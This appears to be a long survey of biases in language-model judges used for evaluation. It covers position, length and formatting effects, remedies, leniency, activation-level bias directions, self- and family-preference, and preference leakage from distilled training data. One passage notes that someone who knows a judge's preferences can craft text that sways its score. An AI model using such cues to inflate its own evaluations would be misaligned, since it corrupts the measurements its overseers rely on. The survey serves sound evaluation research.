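Suppose a judge prefers one answer but picks it only with probability p each time. If its errors are independent, the verdict flips when it picks the other answer in exactly one of the two presentations, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18% for p = 0.9 and 32% for p = 0.8. The maximum is 50%, at p = 0.5, where the judge chooses at random. Mixing easy and hard pairs can't raise the overall flip rate above 50%, because no single pair exceeds it.

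If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, showing it the same pair in both orders will lead it to name different answers whenever it picks the same position both times. The probability of that is q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50% and approaches 100% as q approaches 0 or 1.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied this test to 9,312 verdicts from four families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Overall, verdicts reversed on 55.4% of pairs. Gemma reversed on 78.8%, Yi on 53.4%, Llama on 47.3% and Qwen on 42.1%. A judge that chose by position alone would match Gemma's rate if it picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

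Gemma accounts for most of the excess. The other three judges average about 48%, and Yi is only slightly above the limit. A rate below 50% doesn't show that a judge is free of position bias, because either noise or a milder bias could produce it. But the panel picked the first answer in 77.8% of verdicts, and a preference that strong requires about 56% of pairs to reverse. So in nearly every reversed pair, the judge must have picked the first answer twice.

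Evaluators usually score a reversed pair as a tie, which gives each model half a point. This cancels the advantage of coming first, but it also hides any preference the judge had about the content. Suppose a judge would prefer model X on 70% of pairs if order had no influence, but position decides 78.8% of the pairs, as it might for Gemma. X then gets half the points on those pairs and 70% on the remaining 21.2%, for a total of 54%, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to four.

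The tie label also applies both when a judge finds two answers equally good in either order, which is a stable verdict, and when it contradicts itself after the order is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* therefore counts stable winners, stable ties, ties in only one order and full reversals separately.

### Length: three measures and three answers

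Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether judges favour longer answers, but each measured something different:

| Study | What the judge compared | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Ordinary answers of different lengths | Correlation between the length difference and the verdict | Below 0.011 for all 21 judges |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers with and without a fixed padding text | Share of verdicts that change | About 13% for the MiniMax judges, 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B |
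| Soumik | A short answer and an expanded version with no new facts | Share preferring the longer answer minus share preferring the shorter | From +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 |

The choice of judges can't explain the conflict, because the results differ even for models that appear in two of the studies. Llama 3.3 70B has a correlation of 0.001 in the first study and a score of +0.44 in the third. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a correlation of 0.0025 in the first and a score of +0.40 in the third.

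A correlation between length and verdicts across ordinary answers mixes the effects of length and quality, because a fair judge should choose the longer answer when it is better. A correlation near zero shows that length predicts very little about the verdicts on those pairs, but it doesn't prove that the judge ignores length. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt and a single measure, and they don't claim that length bias has disappeared.

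The padding test holds the answer's content fixed and counts how many verdicts change, but not in which direction. If padding changed 13 of 100 verdicts, seven in favour of the padded answer and six against it, the test's result would be 13%, while the net change would be 1%. Such mixed effects are plausible. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a test of 15 judges, finds that judges penalise obvious filler but tend to reward elaboration that looks substantive, even when it adds nothing.

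Soumik's score does show whether a judge prefers longer or shorter answers, though it rests on 50 pairs per judge. Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences for the longer version are too large to be chance. Claude's −0.12 is a net six verdicts for the shorter version and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a net two, so neither is good evidence of a preference for brevity. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude's score rose to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26.

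So the three results are compatible. Length alone predicts little about verdicts on ordinary answers, but extra text can change a verdict, and which answer it favours depends on the judge, the prompt and whether the text looks useful. Judges can also favour a longer answer when the extra length is useful. In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, and every judge preferred the complete version in at least 88% of them.

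An evaluator can separate length from quality more directly when questions have correct answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is right. A judge that scores 85% in the first case and 65% in the second has a length bias of 20 points.

### Style: the largest bias in Soumik's comparison

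Style bias is a preference for the form of an answer when the content is the same. Soumik tested one kind with 50 pairs, each with one version in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and one in plain prose. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, averaged over both orders. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Style was the largest bias for four of the five judges, though Llama's length score was slightly higher.

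Markdown may be easier to read, in which case a preference for it wouldn't be an error. To check, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions in each of 30 pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the gap is clear for the Gemini models, probably real for Claude and uncertain for Llama.

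The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so there may be no settled human preference to compare with. The judges' preference also varied by topic. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no net preference in creative writing, which suggests that some of the effect arises because headings and lists are more helpful for some topics than others. Even so, when two models give similarly good answers, a judge with a score of +0.7 could decide most comparisons on formatting. An evaluator can avoid this by converting all answers to the same format before grading.

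### Which remedies improved the verdicts

Soumik compared nine strategies: a plain prompt and eight remedies. The remedies were:

- grading in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differ
- a rubric with five criteria
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
- a majority vote over three runs of one judge
- a vote across model families
- a reference answer
- a full combination of remedies
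- a cheaper combination, which asks for rubric scores and reasoning in one prompt and runs it in both orders

The main analysis covers the plain prompt and four of these. The table gives the share of 400 MT-Bench pairs on which the verdict matched the human label, with ties counted as a label of their own:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Cheaper combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
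| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Four remedies and five judges make 20 comparisons with the plain prompt, and about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The Holm correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. In Soumik's regression analysis, five gains are significant before correction and three after it: the combination for Claude and for Flash, and reasoning for Claude. Under McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where exactly one of the two strategies was right, only the two gains from the combination remain significant. The paper gives both counts in different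 places. No remedy clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

Strategies that improved agreement didn't always reduce bias. The combination that helped Claude most slightly raised its preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.73, and raised Llama's length score from +0.44 to +0.56. Reasoning alone reduced the markdown preference, to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No strategy reduced length bias for every judge.

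Some of the improvement probably came from calling more ties. People called 24% of the pairs ties, while Flash called only 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combination. More ties weren't enough on their own, though, since GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21% with almost no gain in agreement.

Ties also explain why grading in both orders seemed to harm the judges on LLMBar, where one answer is always better. Agreement fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik's rule can turn a correct verdict into a tie, which counts as wrong, but can never make a wrong verdict correct, so accuracy was almost bound to fall. If a tie earned half a point, the result would equal the judge's average accuracy over the two orders. Reasoning worked better on LLMBar, raising Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%, a gain that survives correction.

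### Leniency: passing good and bad alike

A lenient judge recognises good answers but fails to catch bad ones, so it has high sensitivity and low specificity. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models each write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had every model judge all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six models as valid or invalid. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

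Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. In 1,000 items with that mix, a judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% passes 888 of the 925 valid items and catches 19 of the 75 invalid ones. Its overall accuracy is 90.7%, lower than the 92.5% achieved by passing every item.

Leniency also makes models look more alike. The measured difference between two models' scores is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 0.21 for this judge, so a true difference of 12.5 points would appear as 2.6 points.

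Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. Jain and colleagues present this as a sign that even a strong model struggles as a judge. But its Youden's J is 0.37, so it separates good feedback from bad better than a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity. Its accuracy on the 1,000 items would be only about 82%, however, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it.

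Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected raised the share to 30.9%, with a sensitivity of 95.5%. None of the judges objected to 26% of the invalid items, so no voting rule could catch those.

The study covers one task, and its prompt may have encouraged approval by attributing the feedback to a teaching assistant and beginning its worked example with a line labelled valid. Judges using Asgari and colleagues' model-written rubrics erred towards rejection instead, so an evaluator has to measure the rates of both wrong approvals and wrong rejections on the task and prompt in use.

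### What happens inside the judge

Testing inputs and outputs shows that a cue changes a score, but not how. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined judges' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while it processes text. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that left the content unchanged, such as extra wording or a claim about who wrote the answer. Seven judges then scored the versions from 1 to 10.

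Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, even when two types that backfired are excluded. The judges' average score without cues was only about 5.5, so a lack of room at the top of the scale doesn't explain the difference. Someone who knows a judge's preferences can still write text that sways its verdict.

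Xu and colleagues compared three open-weight models' activations for answers with and without a cue, and called the typical difference a bias direction. Adding this direction to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered its score, as the written cue had done. Subtracting it from the activations for an answer whose score the cue had lowered brought the score back near its original level. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

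These experiments show that the direction can cause biased scores, which a correlation alone could not show. They don't show that the judge's biased scores always or usually arise this way. When the researchers instead used the direction for a different type of cue, the effect was less than half as strong, though still several times that of a random change. The direction is therefore not simply a general "low score" signal, and the cues seem to act through partly shared and partly separate mechanisms.

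The activations also helped predict which answers a judge would mark down unfairly. On three benchmarks it had not seen, the predictor ranked an unfairly marked-down answer as riskier than a fairly scored one 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text did so about 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) applies a similar method to position. In four judges, a simple predictor using the activations from one order of the answers can forecast whether swapping them will flip the verdict, and it does so better than predictors without access to activations. The predictor may be detecting that the two answers are close in quality, so its success doesn't show why order matters.

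## Preference for the judge's own answers and those of its model family

Self-preference is the extent to which a judge favours its own answers beyond what their quality justifies. Family preference is the same bias towards answers from other models in the judge's family, for example when Claude Opus grades Claude Sonnet. Measuring either one requires a separate measure of quality, because a judge that picks its own answer in 65 of 100 comparisons may be biased, or may have written the better answer 65 times. If independent experts also prefer the judge's answers in 65 of the comparisons, the win rate shows no self-preference. If the experts prefer them in 55, the judge favours its own answers by 10 percentage points, and if they prefer them in 75, it underrates them by 10.

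This objection is most convincing for the best models. Evaluators like to use the best available model as the judge, and that model often competes in the same evaluation, where it may well deserve its high scores.

### Early work on self-recognition

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference in 2023 by comparing judges' verdicts with human votes. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges could recognise text they had written and tended to prefer it. This raised the possibility that recognition causes the preference.

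*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in each of the two usual ways of measuring self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues compared the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers, but a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better. Other researchers compared a judge's scores for its own answers with an independent rater's scores for the same answers, but the judge's scores may be higher because it is lenient with every model.

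A sound test of self-preference checks whether a judge favors its own answers over other models' answers by more than experts do. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 on average and other models' answers 7, while experts give the same answers 7 and 6. The judge has no self-preference, because the experts also rate its answers one point higher, and it is one point more generous than they are to every model. Comparing only the judge's own scores, or only the judge's and experts' scores for the judge's answers, would wrongly suggest a bias, since each comparison shows a one-point difference.

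### Separating favouritism from strength

Awuni and colleagues worked out what this means for pairwise comparison. Their judges and graded models both came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared every pair of families in both orders. The two answers in a pair share one point of support. A clear winner gets the whole point, while a tie or a reversed pair gives each answer half. P(j, c) is the average support that judge j gives candidate c, and it has four parts:

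P(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here μ is the base level, a(j) is the judge's general generosity, b(c) is the candidate's strength, and g(j, c) is the interaction, which is what this judge adds for this candidate in particular. The strengths b sum to zero across candidates. The interactions g sum to zero across candidates for each judge and across judges for each candidate. Since every pair shares exactly one point, no judge can be generous to everyone, so the base level is 0.5 and a(j) drops out.

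The obvious way to measure family preference is to compare candidates within one judge. For family f, that means taking the support its judge gives its own family and subtracting the average it gives the other three. The other three strengths add up to −b(f), so their average is −b(f)/3, and the same holds for the interactions. The result is:

P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other candidates = 4/3 × (b(f) + g(f, f))

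The candidate's strength is still in there, so a good model makes its family's judge look biased. Comparing judges on one candidate avoids this, because b(f) appears in all four judges' figures and cancels:

P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges = 4/3 × g(f, f)

The table gives both measures. The naive scores for Llama and Gemma are calculated from the published support figures.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Naive score | Corrected lift |
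|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.06 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.06 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average score of 0.620, which is 0.076 higher than the 0.544 they got from the other judges. It gave the other families' answers 0.460 on average. The gap of 0.160 between its scores for its own family and for the others is the naive score, and part of it reflects the quality of Qwen's answers, which were the strongest of the four families. The Yi judge also favoured its own family by 0.076, although its naive score was slightly negative, because the other judges gave Yi's weak answers only 0.421. Across the four families, the naive score has a correlation of 0.95 with the models' strength.

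Both measures average about 0.067 across the four families, because the strengths add up to zero. The naive method therefore estimates the panel's overall bias correctly but misidentifies which judges are responsible for it.

The corrected lift still compares a judge with three others that may be biased. When the Yi judge favours Yi over Llama, Llama loses the support that Yi gains. If the Llama judge were fair but each of the other three gave its own family six extra points, those three would each lower Llama's average support by two points. Llama would then show a lift of two points even though its judge was fair. Llama's measured lift is 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 6.0, so the Llama judge may have little or no family preference. The other three lifts are too large for this effect alone to explain.

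### Whether better answers explain the lift

Comparing judges on the same candidate controls for the candidate's average strength, but the Qwen judge might still detect real merits in Qwen's answers that the other judges miss. Because the judges' verdicts alone can't settle this, Awuni and colleagues asked people to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those also had usable verdicts from all four judges. Adding the human labels to a regression on these 248 pairs changed the coefficient for a shared family from 0.370 to 0.382. The coefficient should have shrunk if judges had favoured their own family's answers because those answers were better.

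The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.482), and adjusting for noisy labels can remove only part of a difference in quality. The study also did not include mathematics or code, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied such tasks in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* and found that some apparent self-preference reflects answers that really are better.

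The lift also varied with the set-up, from 0.039 to 0.231 across 72 combinations of tie rule, prompt source and judge size. It fell from 0.067 to 0.037 when Awuni and colleagues left out the Qwen judge. Pairs whose verdict reversed when the answers were swapped count as ties, which lowers the lift. Among pairs whose verdict stayed the same, the lift was 0.211, though many more of those pairs came from Qwen than from Gemma.

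Awuni and colleagues repeated the test with smaller judges at full numerical precision and got 0.066, which they compared with the main result of 0.067. But the main run used larger judges. The closer comparison is with the 0.046 from small judges at reduced precision. The main run and the repeat also used the same answers. If the small or large models of each family wrote those answers, the judges in one of the runs graded their own text, although the researchers describe the study as free of self-grading. One of the two results may therefore include some self-preference.

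A lift of 6.7 points is large by leaderboard standards. It exceeded eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a snapshot of the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard, where the median gap was 1.09 points. The lift is in support, while the leaderboard reports win rates, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Mixing judges from different companies reduces the effect but does not remove it. If the three judges in AA-Briefcase had lifts of the same size, a model from one of their companies would gain about two points, a third of the full lift, and models from companies with no judge on the panel would gain nothing.

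### Regression on human ratings

At Amazon, Spiliopoulou and colleagues had people rate every answer. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness, and the same nine models then rated all the answers as judges. The researchers fitted this regression:

judge's rating = judge's strictness + slope × human score + self-preference (own answers only) + family preference (relatives' answers only) + adjustment for the quality rated + error

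The slope measures how closely a judge follows the human scores. In the paper's simulated example, the slope is 0.8 and the self-preference is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives another model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, around 0.02, but nearly all the models' average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02, so the choice of judge could determine which of the two scored higher.

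Noise in the human scores could produce some of this pattern. The three raters all gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. Noisy scores understate the real differences between answers, so the regression may count the part of a strong model's advantage that the scores miss as self-preference. This would make strong models look biased towards their own answers and weak models look biased against theirs.

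It probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weaker models, also favoured itself. Llama 3 8B was harshest on the faithfulness of its own answers, where the human raters saw hardly any difference between models. The main results also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with ratings from other language models.

### Child-safety grading and rubric grading

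A bias that is not visible in raw scores can still appear in a regression that accounts for the models' strength. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts that pose risks to children, such as a request for help in winning a child's trust. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which were also among the graded models. Raw failure rates did not clearly show that judges graded their own family more leniently.

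The researchers then fitted a regression with a separate term for each judge's strictness and each graded model's failure rate, which serves the same purpose as comparing judges on one candidate. The coefficient for a shared family was −0.350, meaning the odds of a failing verdict were about 30% lower when the judge and the graded model came from the same family. A response with a 30% chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have about a 23% chance under a judge from the same family as the model that wrote it.

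Krishna-Kumar and colleagues call this a same-family effect, but it appears to show only that judges favor their own answers. The regression covers 7,489 verdicts, almost exactly the 7,500 that three judges would produce by grading five models on 500 prompts, and the only one of those five models in each judge's family was the judge itself.

The effect is too small to change the main ranking. GPT-5.4 failed on 58.0% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 on 7.0%. Opus supplies 70% of the panel's combined score, which would be a serious concern if the failure rates were closer. When the researchers removed Opus from the panel, it still had one of the lower failure rates.

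An evaluator without human labels can measure self-preference by using the other judges' ratings as the reference. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six models answer 150 prompts and rate all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. Their regression compares each rating with the average from the other five judges. Five of the six judges favoured their own answers, four of them significantly, and the average effect was 0.38 points. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the strongest self-preference, at 0.82 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none.

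Claude Haiku 4.5's near-zero self-preference may come from averaging opposite biases in different subjects. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested the same model and, according to Casu and colleagues, found that it strongly favoured its own answers on programming and marked them down on medicine. The study also found that judges favoured models from their own family, so a rubric doesn't by itself remove the problem.

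### A test that found no family preference

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measures how much judges favour answers from their own model family. It uses health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, each answered by a Llama, a Qwen and a Sarvam model. For each question, the researchers calculated how far a judge's score for one answer was above or below its average for all three. To isolate the family preference, they subtracted the same figure for human raters, which removes real differences in quality, and the average for judges from outside the family, which removes anything that judges in general liked about the model.

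To see how large a difference chance would produce, the researchers randomly reassigned judges to families 20,000 times. The Sarvam judges favoured their own family by 0.028 standard deviations, while the Qwen and Llama judges marked theirs down by 0.035 and 0.008. Random assignment often produced differences at least as large, with p-values of 0.58, 0.71 and 0.95.

This result is evidence against a large, universal family preference, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The test could have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations for Sarvam and about 0.2 for the other two, by a rough calculation from the p-values. The judges also barely agreed with people on these questions (average correlation 0.09). Still, family preference may be weaker in the languages and subject that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, which the other studies left out.

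### Judges that mark themselves down

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference in 20 models, which all answered the same 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The self-preference score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs that didn't include the judge's own answers.

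LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its score is +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −22.9 points. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three scored close to zero.

Seven of the models were poor judges, picking the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the quality gap was wide. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and two others did little better than guessing. Among the 13 competent judges, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly marked their own answers down and three showed little bias either way.

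The baseline does not cancel a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although the researchers meant it to. They count each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict is stable. LongCat's baseline of 43.4% means that its verdict was stable on about 87% of pairs, but does not indicate what kind of answer it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself.

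The scores also depend on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate as equal. Their ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin for equality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may really underrate its own answers, or the two reference models may have overrated them. Checking the other 19 judges' verdicts on the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations, as in the correction by Awuni and colleagues.

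Yang, Hu and colleagues also tested a remedy on four models with high scores. They asked each model to make separate choices on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as its verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9% and the other three models' fell much less. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

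Judges can also be harsher on models that generate text the same way they do. Most language models write one word after another, while diffusion models fill in a whole block of text and refine it over several passes. In the six-judge study, Casu and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma rated other diffusion models' answers 0.46 points lower than the consensus would predict, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated other word-by-word models' answers 0.21 points lower. Across all six judges, the effect was −0.07 and not significant. The study had only three models of each kind, so DiffusionGemma's result is based on its ratings of two other models and may reflect something particular to those two. Although DiffusionGemma rated these models low, it favoured its own answers by 0.54 points.

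### Whether familiarity explains the preference

A judge might favour related models because their text is familiar, without recognising who wrote it. Models from one family often share training data and methods, so each can easily predict the other's wording. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri linked self-preference to predictable text in 2024. To test this across families, Awuni and colleagues recorded the log-probability that each judge gave to the first 400 characters of each answer, averaged over tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes).

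The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, so a judge typically gave each token about a 50% chance in the first case and 25% in the second. More predictable answers also received more support, and this link was about equally strong whether or not the answer came from the judge's family.

Adding predictability to the regression cut the coefficient for a shared family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even comparison, a model from the judge's family would win about 57% of the time with the first coefficient and about 53% with the second. Family and predictability therefore overlap a great deal, but a smaller family effect remains.

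The 61% is not the share of family preference that familiarity causes. Shared training could make a relative's answer easy to predict and also teach both models the same idea of a good answer. Predictability would then correlate with the preference without causing it. Predictable text may also be better, since a clear and correct answer contains fewer surprises, and a judge would then be right to favor it. In addition, adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients even when it is unrelated to the other variables.

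Researchers could separate these possibilities by rewriting answers to make them more or less predictable to a judge without changing their quality. If support rose and fell with predictability, familiarity would be a cause. Awuni and colleagues suggest such a test but did not run it.

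## Bias passed on through training data

A judge can favour a model from an unrelated family if that model was trained on text the judge wrote. Developers often train a new model on answers from a stronger one because this is much cheaper than paying people to write them. If the stronger model or a close relative then grades the new one, it may give a higher score than the answers deserve. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

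A writer model answers a large set of prompts with its own habits of tone, layout and phrasing. A student model trained on those answers picks up the habits along with the content. A judge related to the writer then scores the student higher for those habits than an equally able but unrelated judge would.

Self-preference occurs when a judge grades its own text, whereas preference leakage can occur even when the judge wrote none of the graded answer and the student comes from another company. Preference leakage also differs from test questions leaking into training data, which helps a student under any grader, including a person or a program. A student can benefit from preference leakage without having seen the test questions, but it loses that advantage when an unrelated judge grades its answers.

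### How the writer and the judge can be related

The model that writes the training data can be related to the judge in the same ways that a graded model can. Li and colleagues study three relations: the two are the same model, one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs (inheritance), or both belong to the same family, as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo do.

All three occur in practice. Vicuna and Alpaca, two early chatbots trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, appear in public comparisons judged by GPT-4.

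### The experiment and the leakage score

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They then trained Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, giving three student models per base model. They started from versions without instruction tuning, because the instruction-tuned ones might already have learned from another model's text. The three models that had written the training answers then judged the students' responses in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

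WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of writer i. The preference leakage score for writers i and j is:

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% and Gemini's student 44.9%, while Gemini gave them 36.8% and 63.2%. Averaged over the two judges, GPT-4o's student had a win rate of 45.95% and Gemini's student 54.05%. Each judge rated its own student 9.15 points above that student's average, which is 19.9% of the average for GPT-4o's student and 16.9% for Gemini's. The mean of these two percentages is 18.4%.

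When there are no ties and the students are about equally strong, the score is close to the change in win rate from swapping judges. Here the swap changed the win rate by 18.3 points, enough to change the winner.

The table gives the scores averaged over both benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues added later:

| Writers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
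|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The scores near zero could occur even if GPT-4o and LLaMA are biased judges. If the two write in a similar way, their students will also be similar, and neither judge is likely to prefer one much over the other. Both judges might still favour these students over Gemini's.

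The large scores are unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. Rewording the judge prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. For the Mistral students of LLaMA and Gemini, the paper reports 13.1% in its main results but 7.4% in its significance test, without explaining the difference.

### Closer relations, larger scores

Li and colleagues tested the other relations on Mistral students, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting point:

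| Relation between writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. The judge's habits therefore had to pass through two rounds of training, yet the score hardly fell. Using new instructions in the second round made no clear difference either, so the habits can pass to a student that wasn't trained on the prompts the original writer answered.

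The drop from 8.9% to 2.8% for different series may partly reflect noisier judging. The judges in that row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker than those in the other rows, and a judge that chose at random would score about zero however closely it was related to the writer.

### Student size, training method and question type

Smaller students usually had higher scores than larger ones from the same family. Among LLaMA 3 students judged by GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score fell from 26.8% at one billion parameters to 23.4% at eight billion. The trend was less regular for Qwen 2.5, where the three-billion-parameter student had the highest score, 35.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn common features, such as formatting.

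The researchers replaced part of the training set with text written by people or by other models. The score rose with the share of the training set that came from the related model, and they found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

The training method mattered more than size. Training students directly on the writer's answers gave the average score of 23.6%. The score was 5.2% when students learned first from human-written data and then from the writer's choices between pairs of answers. Putting four of the writer's answers in the student's prompt, without any training, gave −2.7%.

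Leakage was weakest on mathematics questions, where a judge's preferences matter less because there is only one correct result. It was stronger on programming and writing, which can have several good answers.

### Learned style or real quality

The score compares two judges on the same answers, so a student can't raise it simply by being better. Likewise, a strong model can't raise the corrected lift in Awuni and colleagues' study of family preference that way. But the score only shows that each judge favors its own student more than the other judge does, not which judge is wrong. If people also preferred GPT-4o's student 55.1% of the time, GPT-4o would be unbiased and the whole 18-point gap would be Gemini's error. If people preferred it 46% of the time, the two judges would share the error about equally.

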